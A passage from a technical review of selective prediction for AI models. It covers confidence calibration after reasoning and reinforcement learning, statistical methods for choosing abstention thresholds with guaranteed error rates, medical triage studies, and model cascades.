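| MMMU-Pro-Vision (expert questions) | 0.450 | 0.123 | 0.357 | 0.107 | 0.434 | 0.455 |
| OK-VQA (general knowledge) | 0.525 | 0.241 | 0.110 | 0.436 | 0.478 | 0.502 |
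| Oxford-IIIT Pet (breeds) | 0.710 | 0.231 | 0.120 | 0.525 | 0.264 | 0.223 |

Reasoning made sequence probability a worse confidence measure on every test. On MathVista, the reasoning model was much more accurate than the direct one (80.3 against 63.6 percent), but its sequence probability ranked answers almost arbitrarily. Agreement improved as a confidence measure on three tests and got worse only on pet breeds, where reasoning didn't improve accuracy either.

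Welch and colleagues attribute the problem to the answer appearing in the reasoning. Longer reasoning went with lower confidence, so length doesn't explain the problem. In a more direct test, they hid every mention of the final answer in the reasoning and recomputed the answer's probability. On 3,900 OK-VQA questions, this raised the ratio from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 for direct answers. Hiding the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. The answers stayed the same, so the whole improvement came from ranking them better.

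Masking might also make a useful confidence score, since it takes one extra run of the model, whereas agreement takes ten samples. But it requires finding the answer in the reasoning, and on MathVista even random masking did a lot of damage, probably because it removed necessary steps.

A developer choosing between these set-ups should consider accuracy and ranking together. Welch and colleagues report the area under a curve of released errors as a fraction of all cases, where lower is better. On MathVista, the reasoning model with agreement scored 0.038, compared with 0.143 for direct answers with sequence probability. On pet breeds, the same set-ups scored 0.096 and 0.056 respectively. Reasoning with repeated sampling is worth the extra computation on the mathematics, but on pet breeds it uses far more computation and gives a worse gate.

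### Training models to give better confidence

Yaldiz and colleagues propose changing the training of only the final answer token and keeping the GRPO update for the rest of the response. The new training target gives the answer's token a probability of 1 if the answer is correct, and spreads the probability evenly over all the options if it is wrong. This lowers confidence in wrong answers without pushing the model to write an answer that contradicts its reasoning.

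Average accuracy was 86.3 percent, about the same as with ordinary GRPO, and the ECE fell from 0.133 to 0.085. The largest loss of accuracy was 2.7 percentage points, for the 4-billion-parameter model on commonsense questions.

The targets leave some overconfidence even if training works perfectly. With two options and a 60 percent chance of being right, the average target is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, which is higher than 0.6. But this average rises with the chance of being right, so an increasing function could correct the overconfidence afterwards without harming the ranking.

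Another approach trains the model to state its confidence after the answer. Mehul Damani and colleagues proposed a method called RLCR in 2025, which uses the reward

correctness − (stated confidence − correctness)²,

where correctness is 1 or 0. If an answer has a 60 percent chance of being right, stating 0.6 leads to an average penalty of 0.24 and stating 1 leads to 0.40, so an accurate number is best. With the best stated confidence, an answer that is right with probability p earns p² on average, so the model still gains from being right more often.

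In a test by Ma and colleagues, RLCR averaged 56.5 percent accuracy on mathematics, compared with 60.4 percent for GRPO. They argue that the aims of accuracy and calibration conflict while a model is overconfident. The model can lower its average confidence by writing fewer of the solutions it is most confident in, but those solutions are also more likely to be correct.

Their method, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), therefore rewards the reasoning and answer separately from the stated confidence. The reasoning and answer get the usual reward for correctness. The stated confidence gets a penalty equal to its distance from a target, which is a weighted average of the solution's own outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) and the share of correct solutions in the group. If five of eight solutions are correct and the two weights are equal, the target is 0.81 for a correct solution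 and 0.31 for a wrong one.

The group share matters because the penalty is the plain distance, not squared. If the target were only the single outcome, an answer with a 60 percent chance of being right would have an average penalty of 0.48 at a stated confidence of 0.6 and 0.40 at a stated confidence of 1, so the model would learn to state extreme numbers. Including the group share reduces this incentive but doesn't necessarily remove it.

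DCPO's average accuracy was 60.8 percent, slightly above GRPO's, and its ECE was 0.128, compared with 0.139 for RLCR. Because the two ECEs are close, DCPO's main advantage over RLCR is in accuracy. Without the separation, DCPO's accuracy fell to 57.3 percent and its ECE rose to 0.258, which suggests that the separation matters. On LiveCodeBench v5, a programming test, accuracy was 31.4 percent for DCPO, 32.0 percent for GRPO and 26.7 percent for RLCR.

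A separate model trained after GRPO to predict correctness worked less well, with an average AUROC of 0.575 in the same comparison, against 0.749 for the GRPO-trained model's own token probabilities. The predictor used statistics of the token probabilities, so one that used the GRPO-trained model's internal features might do better.

Wang and colleagues change the ranking directly. Their method, Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization (CAPO), replaces the sum of differences between correct and wrong solutions with the loss

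log(1 + exp(−difference / temperature)).

This loss is close to zero when the correct solution is well ahead and grows when the wrong one is ahead. In the example of two pairs, with a temperature of 1, moving the differences from 5 and −1 to 8 and −2 raises the total loss from 1.32 to 2.13, so this change would no longer count as progress in training. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, they report that CAPO improved the ranking by up to 15 percent over GRPO, with similar or better accuracy.

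CAPO has two weaknesses for use in a gate. It trains on pairs of solutions to the same problem, whereas a gate has to rank answers to different problems. Wang and colleagues report a better tradeoff between precision and coverage when the model may abstain, so some of the benefit seems to carry over. The method also leaves out wrong solutions to which the original model assigned especially high probability, because their reasoning may be nearly right. Some of these could be the confident errors that are most important for a gate to catch.

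The tests of these training methods all used Qwen models with at most 8 billion parameters. They show that reinforcement learning can keep most of its gains in accuracy without making confidence much less reliable, but it is unclear how well the methods work on the much larger models that companies deploy.

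## Choosing a threshold with a guaranteed error rate

A developer can control a gate's error rate even with a badly calibrated score by measuring errors on labelled cases kept out of training. Researchers call these cases the calibration set, although here the developer uses them to choose a threshold and doesn't need to make confidence match accuracy. The guarantee is defined by α, the highest acceptable error rate, and δ, the acceptable chance that the true error rate exceeds α because the calibration set was unusually favourable.

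### One threshold, fixed in advance

Suppose a developer fixes a threshold, runs the gate on new labelled cases and finds no errors among the 300 answers it releases. If the true error rate among released answers were r, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − r)³⁰⁰. This equals 0.05 when

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099.

A gate with a true error rate above about 1 percent would pass the test less than 5 percent of the time, so the developer can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below that. The rule of three approximates this limit as 3 divided by the number of error-free answers.

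The Clopper-Pearson bound of 1934 extends the calculation to samples that contain wrong answers. It is the error rate at which the observed number of errors, or fewer, would occur with probability δ. With 3 errors in 300 answers, the observed rate is 1 percent and the 95 percent upper bound is 2.6 percent.

Strict limits require many labelled cases. Even if no released answer is wrong, it takes 59 released answers to show an error rate below 5 percent, 299 to show one below 1 percent, and 598 to show one below 0.5 percent. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, get almost the same numbers (58, 298 and 597) from a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all error rates as equally likely. Withheld cases don't count towards these totals, so a gate with 20 percent coverage needs about 1,500 labelled cases to produce 299 answers.

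### Why trying many thresholds breaks the guarantee

A gate with a true error rate of 1 percent releases 300 answers without an error about 4.9 percent of the time. If a developer tested 20 such gates, each on separate cases, the chance that at least one showed no errors would be 1 − 0.951²⁰, or 63 percent. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the general formula for N independent tests, 1 − (1 − δ)^N, where δ is each test's chance of a false pass. The result approaches 1 as N grows. Different thresholds on one score share many of their cases, which lowers the chance of at least one false pass, but that chance can still be far above 5 percent.

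A common shortcut is to take the lowest threshold at which the observed error rate meets the limit. Brom and Weigang tested it on models that choose among options described in text, such as which department should handle a message. The shortcut failed to ensure the target accuracy in 147 of 190 evaluations, each with at least 2,000 random draws of the calibration set. Their rough explanation is that the search tends to stop where the true accuracy is about equal to the target, so the true accuracy meets the target only about half the time.

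*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) proves that two remedies work. A developer can choose the threshold on one labelled set and test it once on another, or test several thresholds on a single set and divide δ by the number of thresholds, which is called a Bonferroni correction. With 20 thresholds, this correction raises the number of error-free answers needed for a 1 percent limit from 299 to 597. The candidate thresholds must not depend on the calibration labels, so *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classification, fixes its list before anyone looks at those labels. Of the thresholds whose bounds meet the limit, it then picks the one that releases the most answers.

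### Selection with guaranteed risk

Correcting for thousands of thresholds would be expensive. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, reduced the number of tests with a binary search, which they called selection with guaranteed risk (SGR):

1. Sort the m calibration cases by confidence score, and set the threshold at the score of the middle case.
2. Count the released answers and the errors among them.
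3. Compute the Clopper-Pearson bound, using δ divided by the number of tests, which is log₂ m rounded up.
4. If the bound is below the limit, try a lower threshold to release more answers. Otherwise try a higher one.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, halving the remaining range each time, and return the last threshold with its bound.

For 25,000 cases, this takes only 15 tests. The procedure is intended to guarantee, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, that the true error rate among released answers is no higher than the returned bound. A developer should check that bound, because it can be far from the requested limit if the score ranks answers badly.

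Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the method to ImageNet with δ = 0.001, using about 25,000 images to set the threshold and as many to test it. They counted an answer as correct if the true label was among the network's five most likely. With a 2 percent error limit, a ResNet-50 released 59 percent of its answers, and 1.9 percent of those were wrong. When only the single most likely label counted, the same limit allowed just 26 percent coverage. These networks are now old, but SGR is still in use, for instance in *When should we trust the annotation?*

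The proof treats every threshold as fixed in advance, but the search chooses later thresholds using earlier results on the same cases. Dividing δ by 15 therefore covers the thresholds that the search visits, but not the others it might have visited if the results had been different. This gap in the proof probably matters little when the true error rate falls steadily as the threshold rises.

### Learn then Test

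*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of a threshold as a series of statistical tests. Each test computes the probability of at most the observed number of errors if the true error rate were equal to the limit α. The threshold passes if this probability is at most δ. One version, fixed-sequence testing, starts with the strictest threshold, moves to lower ones in an order set beforehand, and stops at the first failure.

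The table shows an invented example with α = 5 percent and δ = 0.05.

| Threshold | Answers released | Errors | Chance of so few errors at a true rate of 5% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 | 0.037 | pass |
| 0.95 | 200 | 4 | 0.026 | pass |
| 0.90 | 300 | 10 | 0.112 | fail, so stop |
| 0.85 | 400 | 12 | 0.036 | not tested |

The developer uses 0.95 and needs no Bonferroni correction, because a bad threshold can be chosen only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5 percent. Skipping ahead to 0.85 would remove this protection.

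Learn then Test bounds the error rate among released answers for the particular threshold chosen, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration set. The guarantee held in all 190 of Brom and Weigang's evaluations. They also tried a rule that uses a similar bound but picks the lowest threshold that passes anywhere in the list. This rule released more answers on average than Learn then Test in 128 evaluations and fewer in none, but it has no comparable guarantee.

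### Two different error rates

Conformal methods, which Vladimir Vovk and others began developing in the late 1990s, use a calibration set to give guarantees for any model. The original method outputs a set of possible labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to other kinds of loss, provided that the loss for each case never rises as the system becomes more cautious.

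The event that a case is both answered and wrong meets this condition, since raising the threshold can only turn a wrong answer into an abstention. Given n calibration cases, the method takes the lowest threshold at which

(number of wrong answers released + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 counts the new case as if the system will get it wrong. With 999 cases and α = 2 percent, the gate may release up to 19 wrong answers.

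This guarantee bounds the chance that a new case gets a wrong answer, counting all cases, including those the gate withholds. The selective risk is this chance divided by the coverage, so it can be much higher.

If 2 percent of all cases get a wrong answer and coverage is 20 percent, then 10 percent of the answers are wrong. At 80 percent coverage, the same 2 percent means that 2.5 percent of the answers are wrong. A hospital that wants to limit wrong automatic diagnoses per thousand patients may care about the error rate across all cases, but a doctor reading one of the released diagnoses needs the error rate among answers.

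The guarantee averages over possible calibration sets as well as new cases, so the error rate at any particular threshold can still exceed the limit. In a test on outlining growths in medical images, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a limit of 10 percent on the share of the growth that the system misses. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share missed averaged 9.87 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. The average met the limit, but many individual splits must have exceeded it.

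Prediction sets can be misread in a similar way. Suppose a conformal method produces a set of possible answers for each of 100 questions, and 90 of the sets contain the true answer. Twenty of the sets might hold a single answer, which is wrong in 10 cases, while the other 80 hold several answers and always include the true one. The sets are right 90 percent of the time, but a gate that releases only the single answers is wrong half the time. Ndaoud, Radchenko and Rava (2024), in *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal*, warn against treating a guarantee about the sets as a guarantee about the single answers.

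### Conformal control of the error rate among answers

Conformal risk control doesn't apply directly to selective risk, because tightening a gate sometimes raises that risk, as in the first section's list of ten predictions. For this reason, *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) gives a weaker guarantee that holds only in the limit of many calibration cases.

In *LEC*, Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a guarantee for small samples by rewriting the target as a running total. With α = 20 percent, each released error adds 0.8 and each correct answer subtracts 0.2, so four correct answers cancel one error. They went through the calibration cases from most to least confident and took the lowest threshold at which the total was −1 or less. They claimed that this bounds the expected number of released errors divided by the expected number of released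 answers, averaged over calibration sets.

A year later, three of the same researchers and their colleagues showed that the claim is false in general. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gave a case with 25 calibration examples in which the rule's exact error rate is 20.8 percent, above the limit of 20 percent. The total can rise and fall several times, so choosing the lowest passing threshold tends to select one where the error rate on the calibration set happens to be low.

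*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) measures how much this kind of selection can affect the error. If removing one calibration case hardly changes the chosen threshold, the error can exceed its limit by only a small amount, called the slack. On ImageNet, with 1,000 calibration images and a target accuracy of 90 percent, the estimated slack was 0.006, and accuracy without any correction was just under 90 percent. Learn then Test released fewer answers. The slack estimate comes from resampling the calibration data and is not itself guaranteed. The slack is also measured over all cases, so it must be divided by coverage to give the possible increase in the error rate among answers. At 20 percent coverage, a slack of 0.006 could add 3 percentage points.

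### Results on generated text

The 2026 counterexample was published with a replacement method, SC-LEC. It first uses separate labelled cases to find a strict threshold that keeps the error rate safely below the limit. It then uses the final calibration set to lower this threshold by few enough cases that the safety margin covers the possible extra errors. The table shows coverage, with the error rate among answers in brackets, for an error limit of 20 percent. CommonsenseQA is a multiple-choice test, like ARC-Challenge, while TriviaQA requires written answers.

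| Test and model | LEC | Strict starting threshold | SC-LEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 100% (16.0%) | 67.3% (5.4%) | 77.5% (7.8%) |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen2.5-7B | 99.8% (10.4%) | 80.6% (4.1%) | 92.8% (7.8%) |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 63.8% (20.2%) | 37.2% (9.9%) | 39.0% (10.4%) |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 34.7% (19.9%) | 0.4% (12.2%) | 0.4% (12.2%) |

SC-LEC is very cautious. On CommonsenseQA, the larger model could have answered almost every question and stayed within the limit, yet SC-LEC withheld more than a fifth of its answers. On TriviaQA, it withheld almost all of the smaller model's answers. Its confidence score ranked answers about as well on TriviaQA as on CommonsenseQA, so poor ranking doesn't fully explain this. The safety margin equals coverage multiplied by the difference between the limit and the error rate. With a 20 percent limit, a starting threshold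 that releases 10 percent of answers with a 10 percent error rate has a margin of only 0.01, while one that releases 60 percent with a 5 percent error rate has a margin of 0.09.

Learn then Test released more answers than SC-LEC in 51 of 60 comparisons in the same study. It also guarantees the error rate at the chosen threshold with high probability, rather than only on average over calibration sets. It is therefore the better choice for most developers at present.

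Several other methods for language models also bound the error rate among released answers with high probability. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) does so for any uncertainty score by computing an upper confidence bound at each threshold. Conformal factuality, which Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto proposed in 2024, instead replaces an uncertain claim with a less specific one until the result meets a correctness guarantee. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) only tunes its thresholds on held-out data and explicitly claims no conformal guarantee.

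For generated text, the guarantee applies to the whole system as it was during calibration. In the mathematical reasoning system in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge*, this includes how the system generates candidate answers, translates them into formal statements and searches for proofs. A new prompt or model version can change the answers and their scores, so the developer has to repeat the calibration.

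### Exchangeable cases

All these guarantees assume that the calibration cases resemble the cases the gate will be used on. Conformal methods require exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. Learn then Test and SGR assume that cases are drawn independently from one unchanging source, which implies exchangeability.

This assumption is easy to break. A developer might calibrate on benchmark questions and deploy the system for customers, or calibrate on many questions about the same few documents. Labeling can also break it if staff check only the answers that users complained about. Adding more cases of the same kind tightens the bound but doesn't make it apply to the real users. Reweighting the cases can sometimes help.

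Brom and Weigang calibrated a gate for a model called Jev on the English version of a task, with a guaranteed accuracy of 95 percent. The gate reached that accuracy in only 8 of 51 other language and regional versions. In a further test on about 6,000 new items, even Learn then Test failed to meet its guarantee in two of six cases.

*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) avoids the assumption by adjusting the gate during use. It bounds selective risk over a whole run of T rounds, allowing an excess proportional to 1/√T, so halving the excess takes four times as many rounds. The system needs continuing feedback about its answers, and the bound is weak in the early rounds.

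### Weak scores and low coverage

A valid guarantee doesn't require a good confidence score. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 10 percent of cases and its score is a random number. The true error rate is then 10 percent at every threshold. If the limit is 2 percent, no threshold meets it, so Learn then Test with δ = 0.05 will correctly withhold every answer in at least 95 percent of calibration runs, which makes the gate useless.

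A better score increases coverage under the same error limit. On ImageNet, Geifman and El-Yaniv compared softmax probability with a score that measures how much the output varies when random parts of the network are switched off. At 60 percent coverage, the error rate was 10 percent with softmax probability and more than 20 percent with the other score. With a 10 percent error limit, a developer could release about 60 percent of answers using softmax probability, but far fewer using the other score.

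If even the clearest inputs leave a 5 percent chance that the best possible answer is wrong, no threshold on any score can achieve 99 percent accuracy. Brom and Weigang prove a general version of this and note that only more information about each case, or an easier question, can raise the highest achievable accuracy.

### Averages that hide a bad subgroup

A guaranteed error rate across all released answers may not hold within a particular group of users. Suppose a gate releases 900 answers to a majority group, with 9 errors, and 100 answers to a minority group, with 11 errors. The overall error rate is 2 percent, but it is 1 percent for the majority and 11 percent for the minority. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) warns that a single threshold can meet the overall limit while exceeding it in a minority group, and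 that nothing in the procedure detects this.

A developer can instead calibrate a separate threshold for each group. *Conditional Performance Guarantee for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) proves that each group then gets its own guarantee. However, with ten groups and δ = 0.05 for each, the chance that all ten guarantees hold could be as low as 60 percent if the groups have independent calibration sets. A joint guarantee for all the groups requires a smaller δ for each one.

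Separate thresholds also need many more labels. To show that a group's error rate is below 1 percent, the developer needs at least 299 released answers from that group, all correct. If the group makes up 5 percent of cases and the gate releases answers for 20 percent of them, getting 299 released answers takes about 30,000 randomly drawn cases, unless the developer collects extra cases from that group.

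## What selective prediction achieves and what it costs

A gate helps only if the errors it stops matter more than the correct outputs it withholds and the work of handling withheld cases. Judging the whole system therefore requires knowing its coverage, its error rate with and without the gate, and what happens to the cases it doesn't answer.

### A trained selector for factual questions

In October 2026, Terven and colleagues compared several methods for making Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, withhold doubtful answers to factual questions. The model had no access to documents and answered without reasoning first. They scored each method with the payoffs behind Chow's rule, at thresholds τ of 0.65 and 0.85.

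The simplest gate used the model's P(True) score. Logistic calibration on 500 TriviaQA questions turned the score into a probability, and the gate released an answer if this probability exceeded τ. The researchers also trained a selector, a second version of Qwen3-14B whose only job is to judge answers:

1. The original model wrote four answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions.
2. A program marked each answer as right or wrong by comparing it with a list of accepted answers.
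3. The selector learned to predict these 8,000 marks from the question and the answer alone.
4. Logistic calibration on the same 500 questions as before turned its score into a probability.

Both gates filtered the same answers, so any difference between them comes from the scores. The table gives averages over the two thresholds. "Error" is the share of released answers that were wrong.

| System | TriviaQA coverage | TriviaQA error | TriviaQA payoff | NQ-Open coverage | NQ-Open error | NQ-Open payoff |
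|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| P(True), uncalibrated | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.075 | 50.7% | 70.4% | −0.229 |
| P(True), calibrated | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Best reinforcement learning variant | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |
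| Never answering | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

On TriviaQA, averaged across thresholds, the selector answered more questions than calibrated P(True) and made fewer mistakes. Nearly all of the extra coverage came from the stricter threshold, τ = 0.85, where calibrated P(True) released only two of 2,000 answers and the selector released 20.9 percent, with an error rate of 11.3 percent. At τ = 0.65, both released about 40 percent of answers, and the selector reduced the error rate from 23.0 to 16.2 percent.

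The selector did better because it ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.852 compared with 0.779 for P(True). Fitting a logistic correction to P(True) on the same 8,000 marked answers made almost no difference, as expected, since the correction can't reorder the answers.

On NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google, the selector did worse than never answering. Its AUROC was 0.787, slightly higher than P(True)'s on TriviaQA, so it still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. But the model answered fewer questions correctly, and the calibration from TriviaQA made the selector's probabilities too high. At τ = 0.65, a selector does better than never answering only if fewer than 35 percent of the answers it accepts are wrong, and 45.7 percent were.

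The program that graded the answers was also too strict. The researchers reviewed 150 responses, including 62 that it had marked wrong, and judged 40 of those 62 to be right. They didn't pick the responses at random, so the review doesn't estimate the overall grading error, but the true error rates are probably lower than those in the table. Correcting the reviewed marks barely changed the selector's advantage on TriviaQA. On NQ-Open, it raised the selector's payoff to −0.004, which is too close to zero to distinguish from never answering. ChatGPT proposed the new marks and one person checked them, so the review is rather limited.

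Reinforcement learning gave no consistent gain. The researchers trained four variants three times each, using the payoffs above as rewards. Making the penalty for a mistake follow the threshold stated in the prompt changed the TriviaQA payoff by +0.051, +0.075 and −0.019 in the three runs. The differences between other variants also changed sign from run to run.

Part of the difficulty is that the training method compares each response with others to the same question. If all of them are answers rather than abstentions, raising τ lowers every reward by the same amount, so the comparison doesn't change and the higher penalty has no effect on training.

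Each run used only 504 questions, so the results don't rule out teaching abstention with reinforcement learning. In an earlier experiment by the same group, a reward that penalised mistakes more than abstentions beat one that treated them alike by 0.167 on TriviaQA. But the model trained with that reward did not clearly beat calibrated P(True) either. The selector is the better choice for a developer with a small budget, since training it three times took 1.9 hours, compared with 23.7 hours for the twelve reinforcement learning runs.

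### Letting the model decide

A language model can also choose to abstain without an external rule for withholding its answers. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether internal confidence causes such abstentions. They first gave models 1,000 factual questions with four options each, then repeated the questions with a fifth option to abstain.

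OpenAI's older GPT-4o got 63.7 percent right in the first round. In the second, it got 30.0 percent right and 13.4 percent wrong, and abstained on the rest. The error rate among its answers fell only from 36.3 to 30.9 percent. Per 1,000 questions, it lost a net 337 correct answers and avoided 229 wrong ones, which is not much better than withholding answers at random. The prompt may have encouraged too much caution, because it included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them did.

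GPT-4o's confidence in the first round predicted its later abstentions far better than the difficulty of the question did. To test whether the link is causal, the researchers altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google:

1. They picked 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was weak. Its answers to all 50 were correct.
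2. They subtracted the average internal activity on the weak set from that on the strong set, which gave a direction of higher confidence.
3. They added this direction to the model's activity on 500 other questions, or subtracted it.

Without any change, the model abstained on 28.2 percent of the questions. The strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5 percent, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0 percent.

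This is good evidence that the direction controls abstention, but it is less clear that it represents confidence in being right. The researchers chose the 50 questions by the gap between the probability of the best answer and that of the abstention option, and the model abstains when that gap is negative. The direction may therefore partly represent the choice to abstain. The extra abstentions were also poorly targeted at wrong answers. Going from the strongest push towards high confidence to the strongest push towards low confidence cut coverage from 93 to 33.5 percent but raised accuracy on the answered questions only from 53.7 to 59.2 percent.

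The models adjusted how often they abstained when the prompt stated a threshold, but not accurately. When GPT-4o's confidence was 80 percent, it abstained half the time at a stated threshold of about 46 percent, though it should nearly always have answered. Gemma almost never abstained at thresholds below 80 percent until the researchers tried 20 rewordings of the prompt and picked the one that worked best. These results, like Moon's, suggest using a gate outside the model when the abstention rate has to be predictable.

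### A disease score in breast screening

The largest randomised evidence on sorting cases with AI comes from MASAI, a Swedish mammography trial described by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The table covers the first 39,690 scored examinations.

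| Risk score | Examinations | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 | one |
| 8 to 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 | one |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 | two |

The risk score estimates the likelihood of cancer, not the likelihood that the software is right. A score of 1 can reflect high confidence that a breast is healthy. A score of 10 doesn't reflect near-certainty of cancer, since screening found it in only 1 of every 14 women with that score. A confidence score would be high at both ends of the scale and low where the software can't distinguish cancer from healthy tissue. The software also withheld nothing, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram and made the decision.

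Sorting the examinations reduced the number of readings by 44.3 percent, from 83,231 to 46,345, for groups of almost equal size. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the outcome for all 105,934 women. Screening found 80.5 percent of cancers in the AI group and 73.8 percent in the control group, with the same rate of false alarms. Between screenings, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women appeared in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. Screening had missed these cancers or they had grown since. The difference could be chance, but the result makes a serious loss of safety unlikely.

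The trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the sorting, because the radiologists also saw the risk scores, and the software marked suspicious areas in examinations with scores of 8 or more.

### Diagnoses with real abstention

The Radiological Society of North America's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a system that abstains. Sarah Verboom and colleagues in the Netherlands had software estimate both the probability of cancer and its own uncertainty. If the software was certain, its decision stood without a radiologist seeing the mammogram. Otherwise, two radiologists read it as usual.

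The measure of uncertainty was the entropy of the predicted probability of cancer in the most suspicious region. This entropy is low when the probability is near 0 or 1 and highest at 0.5, so it turns a disease score into a confidence score.

The researchers set the thresholds on half of 41,469 examinations and tested them on the other half. The software decided 38 percent of cases alone. The whole system would have found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 for two radiologists, and recalled about as many women for further tests. But it would have missed one cancer that the radiologists found, because the software was certain that the examination was normal. The study used old records, so it can't show how radiologists would behave if they saw only the harder cases.

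A simpler way to abstain using a disease score is to withhold results in the middle of the scale. Rothaus, Grün and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system*, studied software that scores retinal scans from 0 to 100 to help decide whether a patient needs another eye injection. They deferred scans scoring 33 to 64 to a specialist. The table compares this gate with GPT-4o's abstentions and two other medical gates. The last two columns show how many correct outputs each system withheld per error withheld, and what that ratio would have been if it had withheld cases at random.

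| System | Withheld | Error before | Error after | Correct withheld per error | At random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour scans | 1.8% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 0.5 | 28 |
| Retinal scans | 21.6% | 11.4% | 7.7% | 3.0 | 7.8 |
| Endoscopy images | 75% | 31.7% | 14.8% | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o, own abstentions | 56.6% | 36.3% | 30.9% | 1.5 | 1.8 |

In *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, the gate withheld only 18 of 1,000 outputs, 12 of which were wrong, but it released the other 22 errors. The retinal gate caught 22 of 47 errors but also withheld 67 correct recommendations. In 20 of the 25 errors that remained, the software failed to recommend an injection that the patient needed.

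*Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* tested selective prediction on images of the digestive tract whose resolution had changed. Accuracy rose to 85.2 percent when the system answered only the most confident quarter of cases, but it still missed 39 percent of the abnormal images in that quarter. Most of the gain came from recognising normal images as normal, so doctors would still have to find most of the disease.

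The error rate after gating covers only the released cases, but a clinic needs the error rate of the whole process. In the retinal study, specialists' routine decisions were right 93.2 percent of the time. If they did equally well on the 89 deferred scans, they would make about 6 errors. Adding the software's 25 errors on the released scans gives a total of about 31 in 412 scans. Specialists deciding all 412 would make about 28. The combined process would be almost as accurate while needing specialists for about a fifth of the cases.

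That estimate is optimistic because deferred scans are likely to be harder for specialists too. Rothaus and colleagues also derived the deferral range from the same patients they tested it on.

### Sending doubtful cases to a larger model

A cascade sends each query to a cheap model first and passes it to a larger model if the first one's confidence is low. If the small model costs c per run, the large one costs C, and the system passes on a share e of the queries, the average cost of a query is

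k × c + e × C,

where k is how many times the small model runs. Suppose the large model costs ten times as much as the small one and the system passes on 30 percent of queries. With one run of the small model, the cascade costs 4 units per query instead of 10. If the confidence score requires five sampled answers, it costs 8, and with ten samples it costs 13, which is more than always using the large model. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) points out that a router that picks a model from the question alone avoids this cost, since it never has to run the small model on queries meant for the large one.

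Cascades can save a lot of money and time when the small model's confidence is informative. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested cascades for scoring educational assessments, pairing a small and a large model from the same company. The cascade cut costs by 76 percent for Claude, 49 percent for GPT and 81 percent for Gemini compared with always using the large model, and it cut median waiting time by 61 to 82 percent. Scoring quality, measured by kappa (agreement corrected for chance), fell by 0.017 for Claude and 0.007 for GPT. Either drop could be due to chance, though the Claude data are also consistent with a loss of up to 0.039.

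Other small models produce confidence scores that a cascade cannot use. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) found that, on five datasets, the average entropy of the models' token probabilities was close to zero for both right and wrong answers. No threshold on such a score can pick out the queries that need a larger model.

The best score also depends on the task. According to *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, agreement between sampled answers works less well on short factual questions that the model often gets wrong, where token probability does better. According to the same paper, no earlier cascade study is known to have checked whether the text of the question predicts errors as well as confidence scores do. Some of the apparent value of confidence scores may therefore come from recognising hard questions, which a router could do before running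 any model.

### Filtering attempts at a problem

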